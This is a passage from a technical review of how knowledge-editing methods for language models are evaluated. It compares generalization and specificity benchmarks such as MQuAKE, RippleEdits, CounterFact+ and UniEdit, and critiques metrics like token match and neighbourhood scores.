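In March 2025, He, Song and Sun published an independent critique, *Knowledge Updating?*. They tested ten editors with free generation on zsRE and a dataset of false Wikidata facts, making 10 to 100 edits in sequence. No editor did well on all four measures (efficacy, generalization, specificity and reasoning from the new fact). They say that WISE is less suitable for free generation because it makes only token-level corrections, which is consistent with its low scores in the other study.

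He and colleagues conclude that people should not change a model's weights at all for small updates. Their alternative, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), keeps the new facts as text. A retriever finds the facts closest to a question, the model decides which are relevant, and only those go into the prompt. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* also finds SCR better and more stable than editors that change weights, and recommends retraining when many facts need updating. These results support the suspicion that the editors left out of the controlled study would have done better in it.

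Other groups have adopted the protocol. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* uses free generation as one of its core measures. Yang, Tang and colleagues use WILD to evaluate LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method that makes repeated passes over all the edits in small batches instead of finishing one edit before starting the next. They report 98.97% efficacy after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. High scores are therefore possible under the realistic protocol, at least when the target includes the end marker.

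Ikram and colleagues use the same stopping signals, the same judge and the same judging instructions, with a limit of 40 generated tokens. They also make two useful additions: scores with and without the instruction, and a baseline for the unedited model. These are some of their efficacy scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 zsRE edits, in percent:

| Editor | With the instruction | Bare question |
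|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 25.2 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 |

The baseline is far below the 38.1% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model with the token match ratio. Different versions of zsRE may explain part of the gap, but most of the 38.1% is probably credit for easily guessed tokens. Free generation with a judge therefore makes zsRE scores much easier to interpret.

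Under the realistic protocol, the ranking still depends on the prompt. CrispEdit leads when the prompt includes the instruction, but without it CrispEdit-Seq, the version for edits that arrive over time, leads by 15 points. Reporting a single score for each method would hide this change.

The two papers also report very different scores for LocFT-BF. On zsRE, it scores 98.97% in the paper that introduced it but 69.5% when Ikram and colleagues test it on the same model with the same number of edits. On CounterFact, the two scores are 99.7% and 61.1%. For AlphaEdit, Ikram and colleagues report a higher score than the earlier paper on zsRE (70.1% against 64.5%) but a lower one on CounterFact (74.9% against 94.3%).

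A missing end marker could explain part of the difference for LocFT-BF. Yang, Tang and colleagues added an end marker for every editor, whereas Ikram and colleagues say they ran the competing editors with EasyEdit's code and settings. The steep fall to 25.2% with the bare question would fit a model that fails to stop after its answer. But the editor's settings may also have differed, and each paper ranks its own method first. Two papers' WILD scores for the same editor can thus differ by nearly 30 points, so comparing them also requires knowing the prompt, the training target and the editor's settings.

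## Generalization: paraphrases and logical consequences

A model can pass a strict free-generation test and still give the new answer only when the question resembles the edit prompt. Standard generalization tests check for this by rewording the prompt, and harder ones use questions about facts that follow from the edit.

### What a paraphrase test can show

Shi and colleagues define generalization using an "equivalent set" of all prompts with the same meaning as the edit prompt. "World Cup's winner is" and "Who is the World Cup's winner?" belong to the same set, so an edit should change the answer to both. A dataset can test only a few prompts from this set, and the score depends on how much the tested prompts differ from the edit prompt.

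The rephrasings in zsRE are mostly back-translated questions, which tend to stay close to the original. CounterFact's paraphrases use a different sentence template with unrelated text in front, which makes its test harder. In the teacher-forced tests by Yang and colleagues, average generalization on CounterFact was about half that on zsRE, although efficacy was nearly the same. Easily guessed tokens in zsRE's answers probably explain part of the gap.

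The unrelated text matters because these models process text from left to right, so the internal representation of a subject depends only on the subject and the words before it. Changing the phrase after "Michael Jordan" doesn't affect the subject's key, but adding a sentence in front does, and the edit may then no longer take effect. JEEP, the editor that Shi and colleagues propose, accounts for this by searching for a new value that produces the target answer after several different prefixes, and by averaging the subject's key over prompts with different prefixes. Editors of this kind already optimize for the added text, which is one of the two changes that a CounterFact paraphrase makes.

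Paraphrase tests usually keep the subject's name, so an editor that made the model answer "baseball" to any question about Michael Jordan would pass, even though it had not linked that answer specifically to questions about which sport he plays.

In a progress report on the field, Yao, Chen and colleagues argue that success on simple paraphrases is a poor predictor of how well an edit works in practice. They cite a score of 91.13% for AlphaEdit on such prompts after sequential edits to Llama-3 (8B), but call the text the edited model generates in practice unsatisfactory. For example, a model may name a company's new CEO when asked directly but name the old one when the question is part of a story.

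### MEMIT's paraphrase score on Llama-3

Published scores for one editor can differ widely even on CounterFact's paraphrases. Liu and colleagues report a generalization of 80.3% for MEMIT, and Yang and colleagues report 51.6%. A third figure, 61.5%, comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. The set-ups have little in common:

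| | Liu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 80.3% | 61.5% | 51.6% |
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3 (8B) | Llama-3-8b |
| Records | Multi-CounterFact | CounterFact | CounterFact |
| Edits in the model | 2,000 in one batch | 2,000 in sequence, plus related facts | One |
| Scoring rule | Probability comparison | Probably probability comparison | Token match ratio |

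Single edits score lowest here, even though no other edit can interfere with them. The most likely reason is the scoring rule, since comparing probabilities is usually the more lenient of the two rules on CounterFact. Kwon and colleagues' two paraphrase scores for MEMIT on another model differ by even more, probably for the same reason.

The 61.5% paraphrase score mainly reflects damage to the model rather than moderate success. In the same test, MEMIT scored 62.6% for efficacy, 47.4% for specificity and only 6.2 for consistency. These results are close to those of a model that ranks the two answers at random.

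### One edit, five kinds of question

Harder tests do more than paraphrase the edited fact. *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes the president of the United States from Barack Obama to Joe Biden. The table extends this example to five kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer after the edit |
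|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Who is the president of the USA? | Joe Biden |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the president of America? | Joe Biden |
| Reversed relation | Which country is Joe Biden the president of? | The USA |
| Two-step question | Who is the wife of the president of the USA? | Jill Biden |
| Another fact that must change | Who is the commander-in-chief of the US armed forces? | Joe Biden |

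The reversed question starts from the new answer, so the prompt doesn't contain the subject that ROME attaches the edit to. The two-step question requires the model to combine the edit with a fact it already had. The last question doesn't mention the presidency, so the model needs the fact that one office includes the other.

### Questions that need several facts

MQuAKE is the standard dataset for multi-hop questions. Each question rests on a chain of two to four facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. For example, (USA, president, Obama) leads to (Obama, wife, Michelle). If an edit changes the president to Biden, the answer to a question about the president's wife should change from Michelle to Jill. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of questions for which the edited model's final answer is correct. The MQuAKE-CF part of the dataset uses false facts as edits, and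 the MQuAKE-T part uses real changes over time.

*MQuAKE* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, found that edited models were much better at stating a new fact than at using it. On MQuAKE-T, GPT-J recalled the edited facts almost perfectly after editing with any method except fine-tuning, but its multi-hop accuracy with those methods was far below that of the unedited model, which was presumably scored against the original answers. Prompting the edited models to write out their reasoning raised multi-hop accuracy substantially. This suggests that the models could state the new fact as an intermediate step but had trouble using it internally.

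In later tests, ROME's accuracy declined as the chain got longer. *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025), which proposes a competing editor, reports that ROME scored 38.5% on two-step chains, 30.3% on three-step chains and 16.7% on four-step chains with GPT-2 XL. If every step succeeded independently with the same probability, the two-step score would imply 62% per step, and therefore 24% for three steps and 15% for four. ROME's actual scores for three and four steps are slightly higher, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that longer chains pose a special problem for edited models.

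The position of the edited fact in the chain may also matter. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-step questions in which the edit affects the first step from 359 in which it affects the second. If the edit changes who is president of the USA, "Who is the wife of the president of the USA?" belongs to the first group. "Who is the president of the country where the Grand Canyon is?" would belong to the second, because the model has to identify the country as the USA before it can use the edit.

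By that point, the computation may have passed the layers the editor changed. *CaKE* (2025) notes that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change early layers, while the more recent IFMET changes both early and later layers to improve multi-hop reasoning.

The rank-one paper also gives each question three scores: one for the edited fact in a rephrased prompt, one for the unedited fact, and one for the full question. Without the first two scores, a wrong final answer could mean that the edit failed, that the model had never learned the unedited fact, or that it couldn't combine the two facts.

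A model can also reach the correct final answer through an incorrect intermediate one. For example, it may identify the wrong person but still name the right country if both people are citizens of the same country. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is correct as well. This metric requires the model to write out its steps.

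### Why the old answer comes back

Zhang and colleagues suspect that edited models fail on multi-hop questions because they keep part of the old fact. In their example, the model still associates the presidency with Obama strongly enough to answer "Michelle". To test this, they edited GPT-J with ROME and measured how strongly each edit prompt still pointed to the original answer:

Retain Score = (Dₒ − μ) / σ

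Here Dₒ is the model's raw score for the original answer, before conversion to a probability, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores across the vocabulary. A value of 5 means the original answer scores five standard deviations above the mean.

They sorted the questions by the total Retain Score of each question's edits. At higher totals, the model gave the original answer more often and the correct new answer less often. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because questions with several edits tend to have higher totals and may be harder anyway. Their editor, KELE, provides better evidence. It also lowers the score of the original answer if that answer is among the model's top candidates, and they report that it substantially improves multi-hop accuracy on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

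Paraphrase tests can easily miss traces of the old answer, because an edit passes if the new answer ranks first, even when the old one is a close second.

### Versions and errors of MQuAKE

MQuAKE scores also depend on which version of the dataset is used. *CaKE*, for instance, uses MQuAKE-T and two subsets of the false-fact data, MQuAKE-CF-3k and MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2. A corrected version, MQuAKE-Remastered, fixes errors that researchers later found in the dataset.

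Correct answers can be marked wrong when a tester applies the edits from many records at once. Suppose one record changes the US president to Biden, and the expected answer to its question about the president's wife is "Jill Biden". If another record gives Biden a different wife, a model that has learned both edits will name the new wife, and its answer to the first record's question will be marked wrong.

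*MQuAKE* reports that multi-hop accuracy fell further for all methods when the researchers applied the edits from more records at once, up to 3,000 records of false facts and 1,868 of real changes. Interference between edits inside the model could explain the drop, but conflicts between records may have contributed.

### Ripple effects

RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues (2024), tests a wider range of consequences, and also checks whether facts that should stay the same do so. It has six types of test:

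- Logical generalization: facts that follow from the meaning of the relation. If an edit gives Anna a brother called Ben, then Anna must be Ben's sister.
- Compositionality I: two-step questions in which the edited fact is the first step.
- Compositionality II: two-step questions in which it is the second step.
- Subject aliasing: the edited fact with another name for the subject.
- Preservation, also called forgetfulness: other correct answers to the same question. If Anna already had a brother called Carl, she should still have him after the edit adds Ben.
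- Relation specificity: other facts about the subject, such as Anna's nationality.

The newest results come from Huang and colleagues, who made 839 edits to each of three models, in successive batches of 10. They report five of these scores for each editor, and their "RE" score appears to combine the two kinds of compositionality. These are percentages for Llama-3 (8B):

| Editor | Efficacy | Logical generalization | Compositionality | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity | Preservation |
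|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

Efficacy is above 95% for every editor in the table, but none gets more than 58.2% of the compositional questions right. Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, plans changes to a fact and its related facts together, and refuses edits that look likely to fail. It made 96.3% of the requested edits. Without the refusals, its compositionality score drops to 52.5%, which is still above SAKE's.

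These scores don't show how well a model works out the consequences of an edit by itself, because Huang and colleagues generated related facts for every edit and gave them to all the editing methods as further facts to write into the model. The table also lacks a pre-edit baseline, which matters because Pohl and colleagues found that unedited models can already score high on this dataset.

A separate analysis of GPT-J shows both kinds of failure. On average over five editors, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did. For 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same, the model's answer went from correct to wrong.

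### Learning a fact from a text

New information usually arrives as text rather than as a triple. *MULFE* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses short passages as edit requests and sorts the test questions into three levels. One passage reports that Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan was elected president of the United Arab Emirates.

1. At level 1, the model completes a fragment of the passage, such as "is elected as the 3rd president of".
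2. At level 2, it answers a reworded question, such as who was elected president on that date.
3. At level 3, it has to reason or summarize, for example by naming the event that led to the election.

The evaluation set has 285 passages and 2,300 questions, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers revised by hand. They scored freely generated answers by exact match. These are the percentages for GPT-J:

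| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited GPT-J) | 8.5 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Passage placed in the prompt | 85.3 | 70.3 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 76.2 | 52.8 | 23.7 |
| MEMIT | 20.4 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| SIDE | 73.2 | 59.6 | 36.0 |

GPT-J gets only 38.7% at level 3 even with the passage in the prompt, so fine-tuning's low score there must be partly due to the questions, the model's reasoning, or the strictness of exact match. If the unedited model's score is set to zero and its score with the passage in the prompt to 100%, fine-tuning achieves 88% of the possible gain at level 1, 72% at level 2 and 53% at level 3, which is a less steep decline than in the raw scores.

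MEMIT's scores are low at every level, partly because it can't take a passage as input, so Wang and colleagues first had to reduce each passage to triples, which can lose information. Their own method, SIDE, trains the model to give the same answers without the passage as it gives with the passage in the prompt. At level 3, SIDE recovers about 91% of the possible gain.

### Combining the tests

In *UniEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine most of these tests in one dataset of 311,142 records from 25 fields of knowledge. They start from a Wikidata triple and add neighbouring triples to form a chain. The chain becomes a generalization test if it contains the whole edited fact, and a specificity test otherwise. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then turns the chains into sentences.

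A single question can combine several difficulties. One edit places a genetic variant on human chromosome 3, and the model must then name the variant "located on the same chromosome as MIR1263". To do so, it has to retrieve MIR1263's location, reverse the edited relation and give the variant's other name.

These are the results for Llama-3.1 (8B) in percent. The last column applies the baseline correction used above for zsRE.

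| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Share of the available improvement in generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 43.7 | 51.8 | |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 36 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | −1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 7 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 0 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 66 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 78 |

GRACE's score of 51.9% is barely above the unedited model's, so without that baseline it would wrongly suggest that half of GRACE's edits generalize. Unsuccessful edits don't fully explain ROME's failure, since on GPT-J its efficacy is 99.0% but it achieves only 18% of the available improvement in generalization.

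IKE, which puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt, does best. SERAC, which sends relevant questions to a separately trained model, comes second. Chen and colleagues attribute both methods' success to what they learn from examples or prior training, and note that both have lower specificity.

The high baseline suggests that the score gives credit for single tokens. Some answers are also easy to guess because the questions are yes-or-no questions about whether two descriptions refer to the same thing.

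Other questions have more than one right answer. For example, chromosome 3 carries many genetic variants, and the model cannot determine which one the dataset lists as correct. Chen and colleagues exclude ambiguous steps in the middle of a chain, but their published procedure does not check whether the final answer is ambiguous.

### When it is unclear what should change

All these tests assume that someone knows which other facts should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often undetermined. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the real one, but for many changes it is unclear which world that is.

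Ordinary edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible new addresses and little reason to prefer one. The problem is worse for extreme edits. A model that accepted that the moon was made of cheese would have to revise the history of the solar system, and nobody can specify the correct answers for testing those revisions.

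The edit request also gives no source or context. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and whether the tower had moved. Their conclusions would depend on what they already believed. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier editing study that accounts for a model's background beliefs.

Many consequences of an edit are only probable, which makes them hard to label. For example, if biologists classify a new species as a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change. Experts may disagree about the new probability, and the average of their estimates may not match any expert's view.

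MQuAKE and RippleEdits mostly test consequences that are certain if everything else stays the same. For example, if an edit changes who the president is, the answer to "Who is the president's wife?" must also change, assuming that nobody has remarried. This gives the questions clear answers, but the assumption is itself a choice about which other facts the edit leaves unchanged.

Real facts avoid much of the problem because evaluators can look up the consequences. MQuAKE-T uses real changes, MULFE uses mostly descriptions of recent entities and events, and UniEdit takes its edits and their consequences from Wikidata. Hase and colleagues also recommend facts that became true after a model's training cutoff, though they doubt that such facts represent every kind of edit people want, such as correcting old misunderstandings. EVEDIT keeps invented facts but supplies an event that explains the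 change.

Huang and colleagues used logical rules to generate sets of related facts, then checked a random sample. They judged 92.5% of the sampled sets valid for RippleEdits, 89.5% for CounterFact and 87.0% for zsRE. Roughly one set in ten was therefore faulty, even though the method generates fairly direct consequences.

### A world with known consequences

Hase and colleagues propose building an artificial world in which every consequence has an exact probability. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from Wikidata facts, with dependencies that they chose themselves. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They then trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on this corpus and calculated what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit:

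P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

The sum runs over all schools. Suppose that 10% of one school's graduates are politicians, compared with 70% at another school. If an edit lowers the probability that someone attended the first school from 95% to 5%, and raises the probability that they attended the second from 5% to 95%, the probability that they are a politician rises from 13% to 67%. The test can then compare the edited model's probability with 67%, without relying on an annotator's opinion.

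A model edited with a minimal form of LoRA gave the new answer to every edit prompt, and its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed the model's answer about a dependent fact, accuracy on that fact fell from 97% to 1%. For example, after an edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make this change. It also didn't accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

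The 1% result shows that the edit didn't spread to dependent facts in this set-up, but the test covered only one editor and one very small model. The standard is also stricter than common sense. In the formula, a person's occupation depends only on their school, so a new school outweighs everything in the model's training data about that person's job. Someone who knew that Coates was a producer wouldn't normally conclude that she was a politician after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of ideal reasoner is open, and a different choice would change which answers count as correct.

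## Specificity: what the edit should leave unchanged

The usual specificity tests are CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts and zsRE's unrelated questions, and a badly damaged model can score well on both. When Liu and colleagues used the editor RLEdit to make 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model's most probable next token changed on 98% of the unrelated questions, but the usual specificity score fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%.

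### What the neighbourhood score leaves out

After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, a model passes CounterFact's neighbourhood prompt "The Louvre is in" if "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome", regardless of the probabilities of other words.

Suppose the unedited model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, and "Rome" and "London" 5% each. After the edit, it gives "London" 55%, "Paris" 25% and "Rome" 20%. The model would now place the Louvre in London, but it passes the test because "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome".

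Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, also point out that neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, even though mentioning it can drastically change the model's behaviour. In one example, they used ROME to edit a small version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" became more likely. They call this problem "loud facts".

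A ROME edit acts through the subject's key. Neighbourhood prompts are about different subjects, which produce different keys, so they test the model where the edit is least active.

### CounterFact+: the edit statement in the prompt

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues created CounterFact+ to test specificity when the prompt mentions the edited subject. It keeps the neighbourhood prompts but puts the edit statement before each one, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". The correct answer is still "Paris".

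They made single edits with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning that limits how much each weight can change. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the original answer was more probable than the target, first on CounterFact and then on CounterFact+.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 78 → 52 | 83 → 63 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 71 → 38 | 79 → 54 |
| ROME | 76 → 14 | 79 → 33 |
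| MEMIT | 77 → 32 | 82 → 40 |

On both models, MEMIT has the best specificity of the three editors on CounterFact, but limited fine-tuning has the best on CounterFact+. Fine-tuning does much worse on paraphrases, so its specificity on CounterFact+ doesn't make it the better editor overall.

On CounterFact+, the original answer is on average 11 percentage points more probable than the target in the unedited GPT-J, but 12 points less probable after an edit with ROME. On CounterFact, the original answer is still 5 points more probable than the target after the edit.

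### Neighbourhood KL divergence

CounterFact+ still compares only two answers, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary, the neighbourhood KL divergence:

NKL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P*(w) )

The sum runs over every token w, and P(w) and P*(w) are its probabilities as the next token before and after the edit. In the Louvre example, with natural logarithms, the result is

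0.90 × log(0.90/0.25) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.55) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.20) = 0.96

An edit that left all three probabilities alone would score 0.

On GPT-J, putting the edit statement in front of the prompts multiplied the divergence by about 11 for MEMIT, 5 for ROME and 1.6 for limited fine-tuning, though ROME's divergence was still the largest. The divergence and the neighbourhood score can rank methods differently, because the divergence measures every change and not just a shift towards the target. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT had a slightly smaller divergence than limited fine-tuning on CounterFact+, but also a lower neighbourhood score.

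The published KL divergences are oddly small. For example, ROME's divergence on CounterFact+ is 0.000018 for GPT-J. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small means the gap between two probabilities changed by less than one percentage point on average. But in the same test, the gap between the original answer and the target changed by 23 points, from 11 to −12. The code probably averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing. Multiplying by GPT-J's roughly 50,000 tokens gives 0.9, which is plausible. The comparisons between editors hold either way, but these figures can't safely be compared with KL divergences from other papers.

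### Does the prompt mislead an unedited model too?

Without any edit, GPT-J's score drops by 20 points when the false statement comes first, and GPT-2 XL's drops by 26. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest the cause is recency bias, a tendency to favour answers that have just appeared in the prompt.

Later research on unedited models supports this. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models raise the probability of any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment. The word's probability was usually very low at first and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" as the answer to a question about Greece by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of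 "Asia". The sentence added in CounterFact+ meets both conditions, since it ends with the target and is false.

Using a larger model may not solve the problem. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) examined how a whole sentence in the prompt affects 26 models. Larger models were less likely to repeat the sentence, but it had a larger effect on the probability of other answers.

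Some of the loss may occur even when the wrong answer does not appear. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions to test unedited models' inferences about a new person or thing. Placing the definition of another, randomly chosen entity before the prompt lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 27.7% on GPT-Neo and from 32.9% to 26.5% on GPT-2 XL.

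The raw drop on CounterFact+ therefore exaggerates the damage. A fairer test compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompts. On CounterFact+, GPT-J scores 30 points lower than the unedited model after editing with ROME, 23 lower with MEMIT and 9 lower with limited fine-tuning. On the ordinary neighbourhood prompts, the gaps are 4, 1 and 4 points, so the edits cause most of the additional drop.

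Even in this comparison, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" contradicts what the unedited model has learned but agrees with what a successfully edited model has learned. If false statements are more distracting, the sentence may distract the unedited model more, and subtracting the unedited model's loss would then understate the damage. A cleaner control would put "The Colosseum is in Rome" in front of the prompt for both models, which repeats the target without mentioning the edited subject.

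### Prompts that mention only the subject

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* avoids the problem of repetition with another test. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model has to complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is". This prompt contains the edited subject but not the target, so a model that answers "New York" can't be copying it from the prompt.

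The researchers made 1,683 single edits and also repeated the CounterFact+ test. They scored every test by probability comparison. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and editor | Neighbourhood prompts | With the edit statement in front | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
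| Llama-3 (8B), unedited | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3 (8B), ROME | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3 (8B), MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |

After a MEMIT edit to Llama-3, the edit's target is more probable than the correct answer on over four fifths of the prompts about the subject's other properties. For example, when prompted for the subject's colour, the model would assign a higher probability to "New York" than to the correct colour. The ordinary neighbourhood score falls by less than five points, so a paper that reported only that score would miss nearly all of this damage.

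*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* traces the failures to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. After an edit, some parts of this mechanism give too much weight to the edited subject. To test this, the researchers copied the unedited model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers of the edited GPT-J. When the edit statement came before the prompt, this cut the target's probability by 54% and raised the correct answer's by 29%.

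They also propose a penalty that limits such shifts in attention during the edit. With MEMIT on Llama-3, the penalty raised the score on the subject's other properties from 17.4% to 35.4%, still far below the unedited model's 92.7%, while generalization fell only from 99.5% to 98.9%. The researchers add that the usual tests encourage the failure, because an editing method can pass them by tying the target to the subject alone.

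### Reference answers the model never gave

zsRE's specificity test has a different weakness: the model may have disagreed with the dataset's reference answers from the start.

To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues had the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 specificity questions from zsRE and used gpt-5-nano to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. They then applied the usual scoring rules separately to the questions where the answer agreed and those where it didn't. They did the same with prompts from Multi-CounterFact (MCF). All figures are percentages.

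| Dataset | Model's own answer | Share of prompts | Exact match | Customary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Agrees with the reference | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 (token match) |
| zsRE | Disagrees | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 (token match) |
| MCF | Agrees with the reference | 51 | 35.7 | 97.6 (probability comparison) |
| MCF | Disagrees | 49 | 0.0 | 81.2 (probability comparison) |

On zsRE, the model agreed with the reference on only a third of the questions. When it did agree, it almost never produced the exact string, since a correct answer can use an abbreviation or a full sentence. When its answer was wrong, it still got 37.6% of the tokens right, so teacher forcing inflates this score as it does for efficacy.

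The difference between 40.6% and 37.6% matters more than either figure. If an edit destroyed all the relevant knowledge, so that every zsRE question moved into the second group and scored like the others there, the average would fall only from 38.6% to 37.6%. This largely explains why such different editors get nearly the same zsRE specificity. The same calculation for MCF gives a fall of about 8 points, from 89.6% to 81.2%. These estimates are rough because questions that the model can answer may differ from the others in ways that affect the score.

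### Comparing the edited model with itself

Liu and colleagues argue that a specificity test should compare the edited model with the same model before the edit, because an edit should leave the model's behaviour on other questions unchanged. The test therefore needs no reference answers. They use two measures, both calculated from the model's prediction for the first token after the question.

One is the KL divergence, with the same formula as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues' measure. The other is easier to read. Let S be the set of the k most probable tokens before the edit and S* the same set afterwards:

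Top-k overlap = |S ∩ S*| / k

If the five most probable tokens are "Paris", "the", "France", "central" and "a" before the edit, and "Paris", "the", "Rome", "Italy" and "a" after it, three of the five remain, so the overlap is 60%. With k = 1, the measure is the share of questions on which the most probable token stays the same. A larger k covers more of the distribution.

The principle predates the paper, since Mitchell and colleagues had already used a KL divergence for MEND, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that theirs is new. Two papers on editing methods from March 2026, *MetaKE* and *SCAN*, also define specificity by whether the model's own predictions stay the same, although the scores reported in *MetaKE* look more like measures of agreement with reference answers.

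### Weakening MEMIT's protection on purpose

A good specificity score should fall when an editor takes less care of other knowledge. MEMIT makes this easy to test, because one number controls how much care it takes. It chooses the change Δ to a weight matrix W that minimizes

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the edits and is small when the changed matrix maps each subject's key kᵢ to its new value mᵢ. The second sum, the regularizer, runs over the keys of other facts and is small when the change has little effect on the matrix's outputs for those keys. λ sets the weight of the regularizer, so a lower λ protects the other facts less.

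Liu and colleagues varied λ from a hundred times its usual value to a hundredth of it, each time making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. These are the specificity scores in percent, with "top-1" for the share of unchanged top predictions:

| λ | MCF: probability comparison | MCF: top-1 | zsRE: token match | zsRE: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
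| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

As protection weakens on MCF, the probability comparison score falls from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the share of unchanged top predictions falls from 95.4% to 74.1%. A reader who saw only the first score would think the edits had done almost no harm.

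Liu and colleagues also say that the usual scores correlate only weakly with the strength of the protection, but their own figures for probability comparison don't support this. They use Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Probability comparison reaches 0.87 on MCF. It ranks all five edited models in the right order, and the only pair it gets wrong is the best protected of them and the unedited model, which it ranks lower.

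A small range isn't necessarily a fault either, if the measurement is precise. If Liu and colleagues used all ten neighbourhood prompts for each of the 2,000 edits, the margin of error would be around half a point, and a 2.6-point difference would be easy to detect. The range also depends on the model. In the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability comparison score fell from 85.5% to 68.5%.

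The evidence against the token match ratio on zsRE is much stronger. Between the strongest protection and the usual setting, the edits change more and more of the model's predictions, yet the score rises by 4 points.

### How a specificity score can rise above the baseline

Every edited model in the zsRE experiment scores higher than the unedited one. If the score measured only preserved knowledge, this would be impossible. But it measures agreement with reference answers, so an edit can lower it by spoiling matches and raise it by creating new ones:

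score after = score before − matches lost + matches gained

If 38 of 100 tokens matched before the edit, and the edit breaks 5 of those matches but creates 10 new ones, the score rises to 43. This looks like a slight improvement, although the edit changed 15 results.

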